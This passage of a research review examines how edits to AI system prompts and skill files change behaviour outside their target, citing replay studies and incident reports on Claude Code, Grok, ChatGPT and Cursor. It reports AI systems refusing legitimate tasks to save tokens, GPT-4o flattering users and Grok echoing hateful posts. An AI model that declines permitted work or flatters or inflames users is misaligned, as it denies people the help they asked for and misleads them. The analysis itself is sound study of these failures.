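| Removing private details | GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Removing private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Legal hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
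| Legal hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Six academic subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| Six academic subjects | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 |

In five of the nine setups, churn (recoveries plus regressions) was at least five times the net change. That ratio is a poor measure of harm because it becomes very large whenever the net change is close to zero. The churn from rerunning an unchanged prompt is a better baseline than the net change.

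When Mitra and Mahmud ran one unchanged prompt for the instruction-following test twice with GPT-4o-mini, 1 of 42 outcomes changed, compared with 10 after the edit in the table. The unchanged prompt was not the one that GPT-5 had edited, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of those 10 changes came from the edit. These tasks need only one response, which may be why they are steadier than the coding tasks in *WatchPoint*. An agent takes many steps, and a small difference in an early one can change every later step.

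These rewrites were large. In the hearsay test, GPT-4.1 Mini's original task instruction was a single sentence telling it to decide whether a statement was hearsay, and GPT-5 replaced it with a six-step procedure. Accuracy on the validation questions, which GPT-5 could see, rose from 76% to 96%. On the 49 unseen questions, GPT-4.1 Mini got 36 right instead of 35. It corrected seven earlier mistakes but missed six questions it had previously answered correctly, so the new procedure evidently helped with some kinds of statement and hurt with others.

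In the first round, GPT-5 changed an average of 4.3 of the prompt's five sections, so the table provides little evidence about small edits. The later rounds are more useful. Outside the academic subjects, 11 of the recorded revisions changed only one section. On the questions used during optimization, these revisions changed about 15% of 633 outcomes and did slightly more harm than good, with 53 regressions and 45 recoveries. However, a one-section edit could still rewrite most of the instructions, and some of the changed outcomes are run-to-run variation.

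Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether GPT-5 would do less damage if it was given feedback on its previous edit. On the hearsay task, they gave it a list of the questions whose answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Its later edits then changed an average of 3.1 of 25 training outcomes per round, compared with 5.2 without the list. But accuracy on unseen questions fell by more than 5 points with or without the list.

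A rewritten prompt can also make a model ignore information that it used before. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) examines a system that stores facts and retrieves them to answer later questions. An edit to the system's answering prompt didn't affect which facts it retrieved, but 15 answers went from right to wrong, and in 13 of those cases the model still received the fact it needed. When asked which outdoor gear company had probably signed up a man named John, the model answered "Under Armour" before the edit and declined to answer after it.

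### Changes inside and outside the target

Unlike these studies, *SkillFocus* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defined beforehand which tasks an edit was supposed to help. It studied *skills*, which are files of written instructions that an agent can use for a certain kind of work. A skill's text becomes part of the model's input, so editing it can have the same kinds of side effect as editing the system prompt.

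Their program read the tasks and listed requirements that many of them shared, such as writing a formula in the exact cells the user had named. It then picked one requirement at a time and had GPT-5.4 edit the skill to help meet it. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the tasks with the old and new versions of the skill. Tasks with the chosen requirement were the target group, and the rest were the non-target group.

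| Type of task | Requirement the edit targeted | Target tasks | Change in target group | Non-target tasks | Change in non-target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with supplied documents | Give the type of answer the clue asks for | 93 | +1.1 points | 107 | 0.0 |
| Spreadsheets | Write the exact formula in the named cells | 89 | +46.1 points | 31 | +16.1 points |
| Research mathematics | Choose the strongest claim that the text supports | 31 | +6.5 points | 22 | +4.5 points |
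| Following instructions | End each sentence with an emoji | 3 | 0.0 | 86 | +8.1 points |

In three of the four cases, performance also improved outside the target group. The emoji edit did not improve performance on its three target tasks but was followed by a net gain of seven tasks among the other 86. Three tasks are too few to show whether the edit failed at its purpose. The gain elsewhere could come from the edit or from run-to-run variation, which Wang, Gong and colleagues did not report for these comparisons.

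The spreadsheet edit is easier to interpret. It told the agent to reopen the saved file and check the values in the requested cells, rather than only looking at the formula. In the target group, 42 tasks recovered and 1 regressed. In the non-target group, 7 recovered and 2 regressed. The gains in the non-target group are not very surprising, because checking the saved file is useful for almost any spreadsheet task and the agent was probably doing it there too. But the second accepted edit to the spreadsheet skill changed results more outside its target group than inside it.

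These results are more favorable than an ordinary edit would produce, because the program kept an edit only if it improved the total score on two sets of tasks. It rejected 13 of the 20 edits that GPT-5.4 proposed. At least three of the four edits in the table had passed this check, and their scores in the table come from the same tasks used in the check.

### Large rewrites and small accepted edits

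An unchecked edit can do much more damage. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to repair a spreadsheet skill after an edit to 4 of its 14 main sections. The instructions were to make a local repair, but the software did not enforce this, and the model rewrote all 14 sections, cutting the text from 2,679 words to 1,450. The program saved the result without testing it. Accuracy fell from 60.5% to 48.5%, with 32 regressions and 8 recoveries.

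At the other extreme, *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports on 27 accepted edits to specialized skills for simulated household tasks. Eight of the edits were followed by a failure, in at least one trial, on a task the agent had previously solved reliably. None caused a failure that persisted across repeated trials. With only one trial per task, some of those failures would have been counted as regressions. Seven more edits changed a skill shared by all six task types. Of the 42 resulting comparisons, only two showed a loss, and each loss was a single task.

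This is good evidence that many edits do little lasting harm, at least when a program tests them first and discards the worst ones. We can't tell from it how often the discarded edits would have done harm.

### Adding skills that the agent never opens

In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) measured the effect of adding whole sets of skills. They ran three coding agents on 486 office tasks, first without skills and then with each of three sets generated automatically from the agents' earlier failures. Across all 18 comparisons, adding skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Every set made the agent fail at least two tasks that it had solved without the set.

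Some regressions occurred even though the agent never opened a skill. A skill's full text loads only when the agent chooses to use it, but a short description of each skill is always in the system prompt. Tank and Nama examined all 81 regressions on questions about financial documents and attributed 14 of them to these descriptions alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they attributed 9 of 13 regressions to the descriptions alone.

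This is the closest the study comes to an ordinary prompt edit, since adding a skill inserts a line or two into the system prompt. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition. They treated a task's failure with more than one set of skills as one sign that a description had influenced the agent. However, they compared every set with the same run without skills, so a task that the agent had solved by luck in that run could fail with all three sets, regardless of the descriptions. Repeating the run without skills would show how many of the 14 cases arose this way.

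The net gains are also less certain than they appear from the totals. After Tank and Nama corrected for multiple comparisons, only three of the 18 showed a statistically significant improvement, all for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

### Real revisions compared with laboratory variations

Tests of real revisions reflect how developers work. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that developers often make several types of change to a prompt at once, whereas a laboratory experiment usually varies one thing. The tests also include long agent tasks, where a changed instruction can affect dozens of steps, and they show both gains and losses from the same edit. They can establish whether a team's last release made its product worse, which a formatting experiment cannot do even if it shows that a model is sensitive to colons.

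Laboratory variations are better than tests of real revisions for finding causes. Muse and colleagues found that performance fell after the first mini-swe-agent revision, but they can't tell whether the new command name, the broader condition for submitting or the ban on further work was responsible. Testing every combination of those three changes would take eight prompts, or 4,000 runs if each prompt were tried once on every issue. Experimenters can also choose edits at random and average their effects, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, while published tests of real revisions cover whichever edits were convenient to study. Two revisions of one agent, tested with one fairly small model, can't show how often prompt edits cause harm.

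In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,608 pairs of old and new skill files from public software projects and picked out rules that the maintainers had added, such as an instruction to run a certain command. For each rule, they wrote a request to which it applied and gave the request to models with the old file and with the new one. In single answers from 16 open models, adding a rule increased the share of answers that followed it by an average of 41 percentage points.

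That effect on the targeted behavior is much larger than the effect on the quality of the finished work. When agents carried out whole tasks, human judges who didn't know which version an agent had used rated the results correct only about 10 percentage points more often with the new file. Testing the new rule alone would therefore overstate how much the revision helps agents complete tasks correctly.

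## Incident reports from Claude Code and Grok

Researchers who replay old prompt revisions choose the tasks, but when an edit causes problems in a live product, the tasks come from users, and the company usually looks for the cause only after they complain. Anthropic and xAI have each published an account of tracing a failure to a few lines of a system prompt. OpenAI traced a similar-looking failure to its model's training. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, described a milder case in which one instruction made the agent give up on large tasks.

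### A length limit in Claude Code

In early 2026 Anthropic was adapting Claude Code to a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra writing made the model better at hard problems but also used more tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce it in several ways, including training and a new line in the system prompt. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, "unless the task requires more detail".

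Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Users were already complaining about Claude Code by then. During its investigation, Anthropic ran more ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

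The line was meant to change the length of the model's messages, so the loss of coding quality was a non-local effect. Anthropic wrote it to correct a habit of Opus 4.7, but Claude Code also sent it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so users of those older models were affected too.

Anthropic did not explain why shorter messages made the code worse. Perhaps the model used the text between tool calls to record what it had found and decide what to do next. The exception for demanding tasks covered only the final response, so the 25-word limit on text between tool calls applied however hard the task was. The drop may have been only 3% because the Claude models also reason before they act. In other models, reasoning first prevented much of the harm from format instructions.

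A drop of that size is hard to judge because Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say how many tasks it contained, how often it ran them, or whether it meant 3 percentage points or 3% of the score. Suppose the evaluation had 500 tasks and 11.5% of the outcomes flipped between identical runs, as *WatchPoint* found for another coding model. Chance alone would then lower the score by 3 percentage points or more in about 3% of reruns. If Anthropic had checked many evaluations and reported the worst result for one model, the drop would be weak evidence. But two models dropped by the same amount on the same evaluation, which is much harder to explain by chance.

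Anthropic also wrote that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but didn't say which ones. The 3% is therefore the line's effect within one prompt, and the same line might have done less harm in the prompt used a month earlier. Such combinations are one reason why removing one line at a time can give misleading results.

### Two other faults in the same weeks

Anthropic found three separate causes for the complaints, and only one of them was a prompt edit.

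| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The second change was supposed to save time when a user returned to an old session by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had acted as it did. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

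These faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. A user with long, interrupted sessions might run into the memory bug, while one with short sessions noticed only that the model seemed less intelligent. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it did not reproduce the problems in its internal use or evaluations.

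The complaints reveal little about the effect of the prompt edit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports about six weeks of problems, but the edit's length limits were in effect for only the last four days. By then, Anthropic had already dealt with the other two faults. The edit also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so ordinary users had never seen that model in Claude Code without it.

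The memory bug could easily have done more damage than the length limits. Cursor found in its own tests that removing earlier reasoning lowered the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex by 30%, although OpenAI measured only a 3% loss for the related GPT-5 on another benchmark. Neither figure is for a Claude model, but they suggest that the bug could have had at least as large an effect as the length limits.

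Evidence from users can't separate the causes either. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the model reasoned less and had started to edit code before researching it. Lower reasoning effort would produce the same pattern without any change to the prompt.

A Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after April 20. The user also wrote a script that ran before each edit to guard against five kinds of mistake, and saw better results. InfoQ takes the improvement as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's results with a script that targets five problems at once can't confirm the effect of one line in the prompt. If the user is right about the remaining instructions, Anthropic removed one request for brevity and left others, which would be unsurprising because long prompts often contain several.

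Anthropic might never have found the problem without the other two faults. Its investigation began in early March, more than a month before the edit. The line had passed every evaluation in the original set, and Anthropic might not have noticed a 3% drop on another evaluation if users had been content. The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt.

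### Old instructions restored in Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI stopped the replies that day and published an apology and an explanation on July 11. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length.

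According to xAI, an update to other code went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. They stayed there for about 16 hours. After noticing the replies on the morning of July 8, the company used ablations to find out which instructions were responsible. It had listed 11 of them in its statement, many of them mundane, such as to answer in the language of the post. It blamed three:

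- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of the post and "Reflect that in your response".
- Grok should "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already says.

xAI made this edit unintentionally, so it had no targeted behavior in the usual sense. But whoever first wrote the three lines presumably wanted replies that were frank, fitted the conversation and were fun to read. The lines contain no instruction to produce extremist content, and they don't mention Jews, Hitler or politics in general, beyond the phrase "politically correct".

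### How lines about style led to extremist replies

Grok's reply depends on the posts in the thread as well as on its system prompt. Telling the model to reflect the tone and context of a post gives the post's author some control over the reply. That instruction was presumably meant to make Grok answer jokes with jokes, but it made no exception for hateful posts. xAI found that it led Grok to go along with them when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

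The other two lines made a refusal less likely. Declining to answer is rarely engaging, and a person looking for attention on X would not do it. xAI said the instructions led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances to make a reply engaging. The line about not being afraid to offend also removed an obvious reason to hold back.

xAI reported that the instructions caused Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. Each such reply could then become part of the context for the next and make the problem worse, since the model might match its own earlier tone as well as the user's. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, similarly wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

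This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. A model that only mirrors the posts it answers would not produce those unless something else in the thread or the prompt led it to.

Some independent evidence suggests that Grok mirrors its users. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people read each one to see what had led to it. In most of the failures, either a user had told Grok to play a character or Grok had copied a user's slang and profanity.

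In one example, a user swore at Grok after asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok swore back but still explained the movement in terms of muscle proteins and heat. Matching a user's tone is therefore not enough by itself to produce extremist opinions, so the lines about bluntness and engagement, or some other part of the system, must have contributed to those Grok expressed on July 8.

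Migliarini and colleagues can't determine what happened on July 8, because X had begun removing the worst posts and the researchers sampled fewer conversations in July than in most other months. Their classifier flagged no threats or attacks on identity groups in the whole collection, although news outlets documented such replies on that day. They describe their toxicity rate as a lower bound because of the removals.

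### A second suspect in the published prompt

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes another recent change to Grok's prompt, besides the restored instructions. Over the weekend of July 4, xAI edited the prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Anyone could read the edit in xAI's published prompts. On the morning of July 8, Fortune (2025) reported that users were blaming it for a shift to the right in Grok's answers.

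xAI went on changing the prompt after the incident. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, list four changes from the following week, which the next table combines with the earlier ones.

| Date in July 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| Weekend of July 4 | xAI adds the lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims |
| July 7 | The code update restores the old instructions |
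| July 8 | xAI disables Grok's replies on X |
| July 9 | xAI deletes the line on politically incorrect claims |
| July 12 | xAI adds a similar line, which again permits such claims if they are well substantiated |
| July 15 | xAI deletes a line on dry humor and vulgarity and tells Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

The timing is some evidence that the weekend edit was not the only cause. Grok had used it for at least a day before the old instructions returned, and the worst replies came after that. xAI also restored a similar line within days, which suggests that its tests had not identified that line as the cause. But the weekend edit was in the prompt throughout the 16 hours, and xAI published no test of the old instructions without it. The combination may have caused the replies, even if neither set of lines would have done so alone.

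xAI called the restored instructions "deprecated", which implies that Grok had once run with them. The company did not say when, or how Grok behaved at the time. If the same lines had caused no comparable outburst in the past, then something that had changed since, such as the model or the rest of the prompt, must have been part of the cause.

Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the blamed sentence about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders could not look it up. xAI was adding prompts to that archive by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish them automatically whenever they went live. Even an exact copy of the main prompt would not have included this edit if other code added the instructions later.

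### The prompt edit of May 2025

xAI had promised to publish its prompts because of an earlier incident, which is a simpler example of a non-local effect. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up false claims about violence against white South Africans in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes, as Czopek recounts. xAI called the change unauthorized and, according to The Decoder (2025), restored the previous prompt.

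The cause is hardly in doubt here, because the unrelated replies mentioned the subject of the edit. The side effects of most edits are harder to trace. For example, a badly written function shows no sign of a 25-word limit on messages, and Grok's extremist replies did not quote the line about tone.

In February 2025, xAI removed another instruction, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users noticed the instruction because Grok's answers about misinformation had changed. This effect was targeted, since Grok was following the instruction, but it still embarrassed xAI. The company blamed an employee who had added the instruction without approval.

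### Forty-one political questions

The New York Times tested Grok's system prompts by putting 41 political questions to the chatbot through its API. The questions came from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters recreated older versions of Grok by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

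According to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), by July 11 Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions (at least 21), mainly those about the government and the economy, and to the left on about a third (about 14), mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Many of these shifts would have canceled out in an average over all the questions, just as recoveries and regressions cancel out in a test score.

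Some of the shifts were large. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, which allowed politically incorrect claims, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

The shifts were also easy to reverse. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the July 8 incident moved Grok's answers markedly to the left, and that another change undid this within days. Grok answered that there were potentially infinite genders under the July 8 prompt, but only two under the July 11 prompt, which instructed it not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

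Which of these changes were non-local depends on what xAI wanted. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke" and had promised to fix it. If the edits were supposed to move Grok to the right in general, its answers on social issues moved the opposite way. heise notes that the gap between Grok's positions on different subjects grew. If xAI only wanted Grok to be more skeptical of the media, every change in its answers about taxes or abortion was a side effect, in either direction.

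The test has an advantage over the company reports because outsiders ran it and compared several prompts on the same questions. If they used the same model throughout, differences in the answers must come from the prompts or from run-to-run variation. A business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers to the same questions, which also suggests that the prompt caused much of the slant.

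But the test doesn't recreate what users of X saw. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, so on X the later prompts ran on a different model from the earlier ones. The reporters also asked survey questions one at a time, with no thread of provocative posts for Grok to imitate. Their results are good evidence that short edits changed Grok's stated opinions on many subjects, but they don't show how it came to praise Hitler.

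### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Two months before the Grok incident, many people wrongly blamed a system prompt for a failure in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About three days later, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

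Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote at the time that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In response, Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* compared leaked copies from before and after the first fix. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The line about matching the user's vibe seemed the obvious explanation, and Willison at first presented it as the cause.

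OpenAI later confirmed that it wasn't. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since long before the flattery began. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also stresses that OpenAI had released new model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and had not merely edited the prompt.

OpenAI itself attributes the sycophancy to training. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in more detail how this happened. During training, the model learns to write responses that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

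In that account, the system prompt appears only as part of the remedy. OpenAI edited it late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce much of the harm quickly, and started to restore the old model on Monday. By this account, a model update set off the episode, and there is no sign that a prompt edit did. The "vibe" line could have made the flattery somewhat worse, since OpenAI did not report testing the new model without it, but it could not have been the whole cause if it had already been in the prompt for months.

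Neumann and colleagues nevertheless list the case among incidents that show how changes to a system prompt can alter a model's behavior. Only the repair is an example of this, because the problem came from training and a prompt edit then reduced it. Fixing a problem by editing the prompt doesn't prove that the prompt caused it. The same caution applies to ablations. If deleting a line stops a bad behavior, the line was necessary for it under those conditions, but the model may have been unusually prone to it for other reasons.

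The "vibe" line also closely resembles the tone instruction that xAI blamed. Similar words seem to have done little harm in ChatGPT over a long period but a great deal in Grok over 16 hours. The two models had different training, the rest of their prompts differed, and ChatGPT mostly answered one person at a time in private. A developer therefore can't rely on another company's experience to judge whether a line about tone is safe.

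OpenAI and Anthropic missed their problems in similar ways. OpenAI's evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company relied on the positive results. Each training change had also looked beneficial by itself. Similarly, Anthropic said its length limits did harm in combination with other edits.

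### An instruction to save tokens

Cursor described its case in a post about adapting its agent to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from OpenAI. The company had once told OpenAI's Codex models to preserve tokens and not be wasteful, then noticed that the agent had become less likely to take on ambitious tasks or explore large amounts of code. Sometimes the agent stopped and replied, "I'm not supposed to waste tokens", adding that the task wasn't worth continuing.

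Cursor attributes this to how OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions. The system prompt takes precedence over the user's message, so a general instruction to save tokens can outweigh a specific request for a large task. Whoever wrote the line probably wanted the agent to do the same work with fewer tokens, but the model could also save tokens by refusing the work.

The agent's words make the instruction a likely cause, though models don't always explain their behavior accurately. The same symptom can also have other causes. *Continually improving our agent harness*, a later Cursor post by Heule and Katz, describes a model that began refusing work as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up. The model said the task seemed too big, and Cursor reduced the problem by adjusting the prompt. Cursor gave no figures for either case, so it's unclear how often the agent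 declined a task or how much the edits helped.

Heule and Katz also found that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally and precisely than Claude, which tolerates imprecise instructions better. If that holds in general, a vague line about waste would do more damage to OpenAI's models than to Claude.

In the same work on Codex, Cursor deleted all the instructions about communicating with the user during a turn, because these models could not write ordinary messages to the user until the turn was finished. Removing the instructions also improved the final code, although none of them were about how to write code.

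### Which failures companies report

No published experiment has reproduced the conditions in these cases. Claude Code was doing real programming work with Anthropic's line in its prompt, and Grok was following its old instructions while people tried to provoke it in front of an audience. xAI said that before a release it tests the Grok bot, with its prompt and tools, against the kinds of people who use X. A code update introduced the harmful instructions, and any tests run before the update did not stop them.

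However, each company investigated itself and had an interest in the outcome. Blaming a few bad lines is convenient for xAI because it implies that deleting them solves the problem and the model needs no repair. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls this a flimsy excuse and attributes the incident to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own politics. It also points out that the restored text told Grok not to blindly follow mainstream opinion or the media, an instruction that was not among the three lines xAI blamed.

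OpenAI's account is somewhat more credible on this point because the company described a fault in its training and admitted that it had overruled its own testers. Blaming the system message would have been easier, and an employee had already done so in public. The explanation changed within a week, which is also a reason to be careful with the first explanation of any incident.

None of the four companies published enough for an outsider to check its conclusion. Anthropic gave one percentage, and xAI gave no rates at all for the three lines it blamed. xAI's ablations may have shown that any one of those lines was enough to make Grok misbehave, or that all three had to be present, and its statement is consistent with both. An outside researcher could add the 11 instructions to the published prompt and give Grok similar threads, much as the Times did with its survey questions, but the model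 and the code around it have changed since July 2025.

Incident reports also cover a biased sample of edits. A company writes one when many people have noticed a failure, and Grok's failures are easy to notice because its replies are public. A private assistant that became slightly more likely to refuse reasonable requests might produce only scattered complaints. The Claude Code problems looked like this at first. One user quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt without telling anyone, so customers could not connect worse performance with an edit.

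Harmless edits and lucky improvements rarely lead to a report. Coding agents' instructions or tools change every few releases, but there are only a handful of public accounts of a prompt edit gone wrong. The other edits were not necessarily safe, since developers rarely publish systematic evaluations of their prompts, as Neumann and colleagues note. Estimating how often edits cause harm would require testing a random sample of them, including ones that nobody complained about.

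## Why an edit spreads, from measurements inside models and of training data

Incident reports and before-and-after tests can show that an edit changed behavior outside its target, but they can't show how. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- *Persona inference*: the model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of character is speaking, and acts out the rest of that character too.
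- *Learned association*: a word or format in the prompt often occurred with some behavior in the training data, so it now triggers that behavior.
- *Competition*: following one instruction takes up processing that the task or another instruction needed.

Suppose a team adds "Be bold and don't hedge" to a medical assistant's prompt, and the assistant starts getting drug doses wrong. The model may now be playing a confident character who doesn't check figures. Such phrases may have appeared mostly alongside advertising copy in its training data. Or choosing bold wording may have left less processing for the dose. Any of these could explain a single failure after it happens, so a better test of an explanation is whether it predicts which edits will spread.

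### The share of layers that a prompt alters

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much a system prompt changes these activations in 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 20 short system prompts in five groups and combined each prompt with the same 100 questions. As a baseline, they ran every question without a system prompt.

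They compared the runs with a measure called *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which works a little like comparing two maps of the same cities. Rotating or enlarging a map changes every coordinate but keeps the pattern of distances, whereas moving one city closer to another changes the pattern. In the model, the tokens are the cities. For one layer and one question, the calculation amounts to this:

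1. Center the activations from the run without the prompt and calculate how similar each pair of tokens is. Call the result for tokens i and j Kᵢⱼ.
2. Do the same for the run with the prompt, and call the result Lᵢⱼ.
3. Calculate how well the two sets of similarities match:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means the pattern is the same in both runs, and 0 means the patterns have nothing in common. Usama and Chang averaged the scores over the 100 questions and counted a layer as altered if its average was below 0.95. Noise alone would rarely produce such a low score, since when they split the data from a single prompt in half, the two halves matched at 0.997 on average.

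The next table gives the average share of altered layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Group of prompts | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 45% |
| Subject area | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7% |
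| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 5% |

The writing style a prompt calls for may explain the order. Length does not seem to, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts. The subject-area prompts give the model a role only by naming a profession, while most of the persona prompts also specify a writing style. Within the persona group, the prompt for a Shakespearean actor altered 61% of layers, and the prompt for a kindergarten teacher who explains things simply altered 36%.

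The share of layers that a prompt altered varied as much between models as between prompts. Averaged over all 20 prompts, it ranged from 4% in the smallest Qwen model to 69% in OLMo-2-7B. Model size predicted this share poorly. The largest LLaMA and Qwen models have about the same number of parameters, but persona prompts altered 82% of the layers in one and 33% in the other.

A prompt can have an effect even when its share is low. Usama and Chang prove that the drop in CKA grows roughly with the square of the change in activations, so a prompt that changes activations three times as much as another lowers CKA about nine times as much, and small changes barely lower it. A simple classifier could still identify a prompt's group from any layer, with an average accuracy of 98%. Small internal changes can also matter a lot, as Anthropic found when safety instructions improved how Claude handled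 harmful requests.

CKA also can't show what changed. One of the four safety prompts told the model that it had no restrictions, the opposite of what the other three said, yet its scores followed almost the same pattern across layers as theirs.

### From altered layers to altered answers

To find out whether internal changes go with changes in behavior, Usama and Chang compared each model's answers under the 20 prompts. They scored overlap based on the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, and treated less overlap as a larger change in output. Models with more altered layers tended to have larger changes in output, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The correlation fell to 0.65 when they left out the format prompts, which change the wording almost automatically.

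Each model contributes one point to this correlation, so it only compares models. It suggests that models whose layers respond more strongly to prompts also vary their answers more, but it doesn't show that, within one model, the edit that alters the most layers will change behavior the most.

Word overlap is also a crude measure of behavior. An answer in iambic pentameter shares few words with an ordinary one, even if both give the same facts. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" alters only one word, but it may be the only change a user cares about.

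Usama and Chang then tested whether the altered layers cause the change in output. They ran each model with a prompt but overwrote the activations in its five most altered layers with those from the run without a prompt. As a control, they overwrote the five least altered layers instead. In 16 of the 17 models, overwriting the most altered layers changed the output more. But they tried this on only ten coding requests and measured only how many lines of the answer looked like code. Some difference was also to be expected, because a layer that the prompt barely changed has similar activations in both runs, so swapping them can't change the output much.

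These experiments compare a prompt of a sentence or two with no prompt. Adding the same sentence to a deployed prompt of several thousand words would probably alter fewer layers, since the model is already processing many other instructions. Still, the results suggest that lines about manner and format affect far more of the processing than their length would imply, which is compatible with all three explanations.

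### Inferring a character from the prompt

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of persona inference. A language model is first trained to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, which requires some representation of what each would say. Later training makes one character, the helpful Assistant, the default. On this view, the model uses whatever it has learned or read about the Assistant to infer the character's other traits.

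Much of their evidence comes from retraining. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways too, so the model's other answers changed to match. The broader change did not appear when the training examples included an explicit request for insecure code, because writing bad code on request is no sign of malice.

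Similar reasoning applies to a system prompt. Grok's instructions to be blunt, engaging and unafraid to offend could describe a kind of online provocateur who also holds opinions the instructions never mention.

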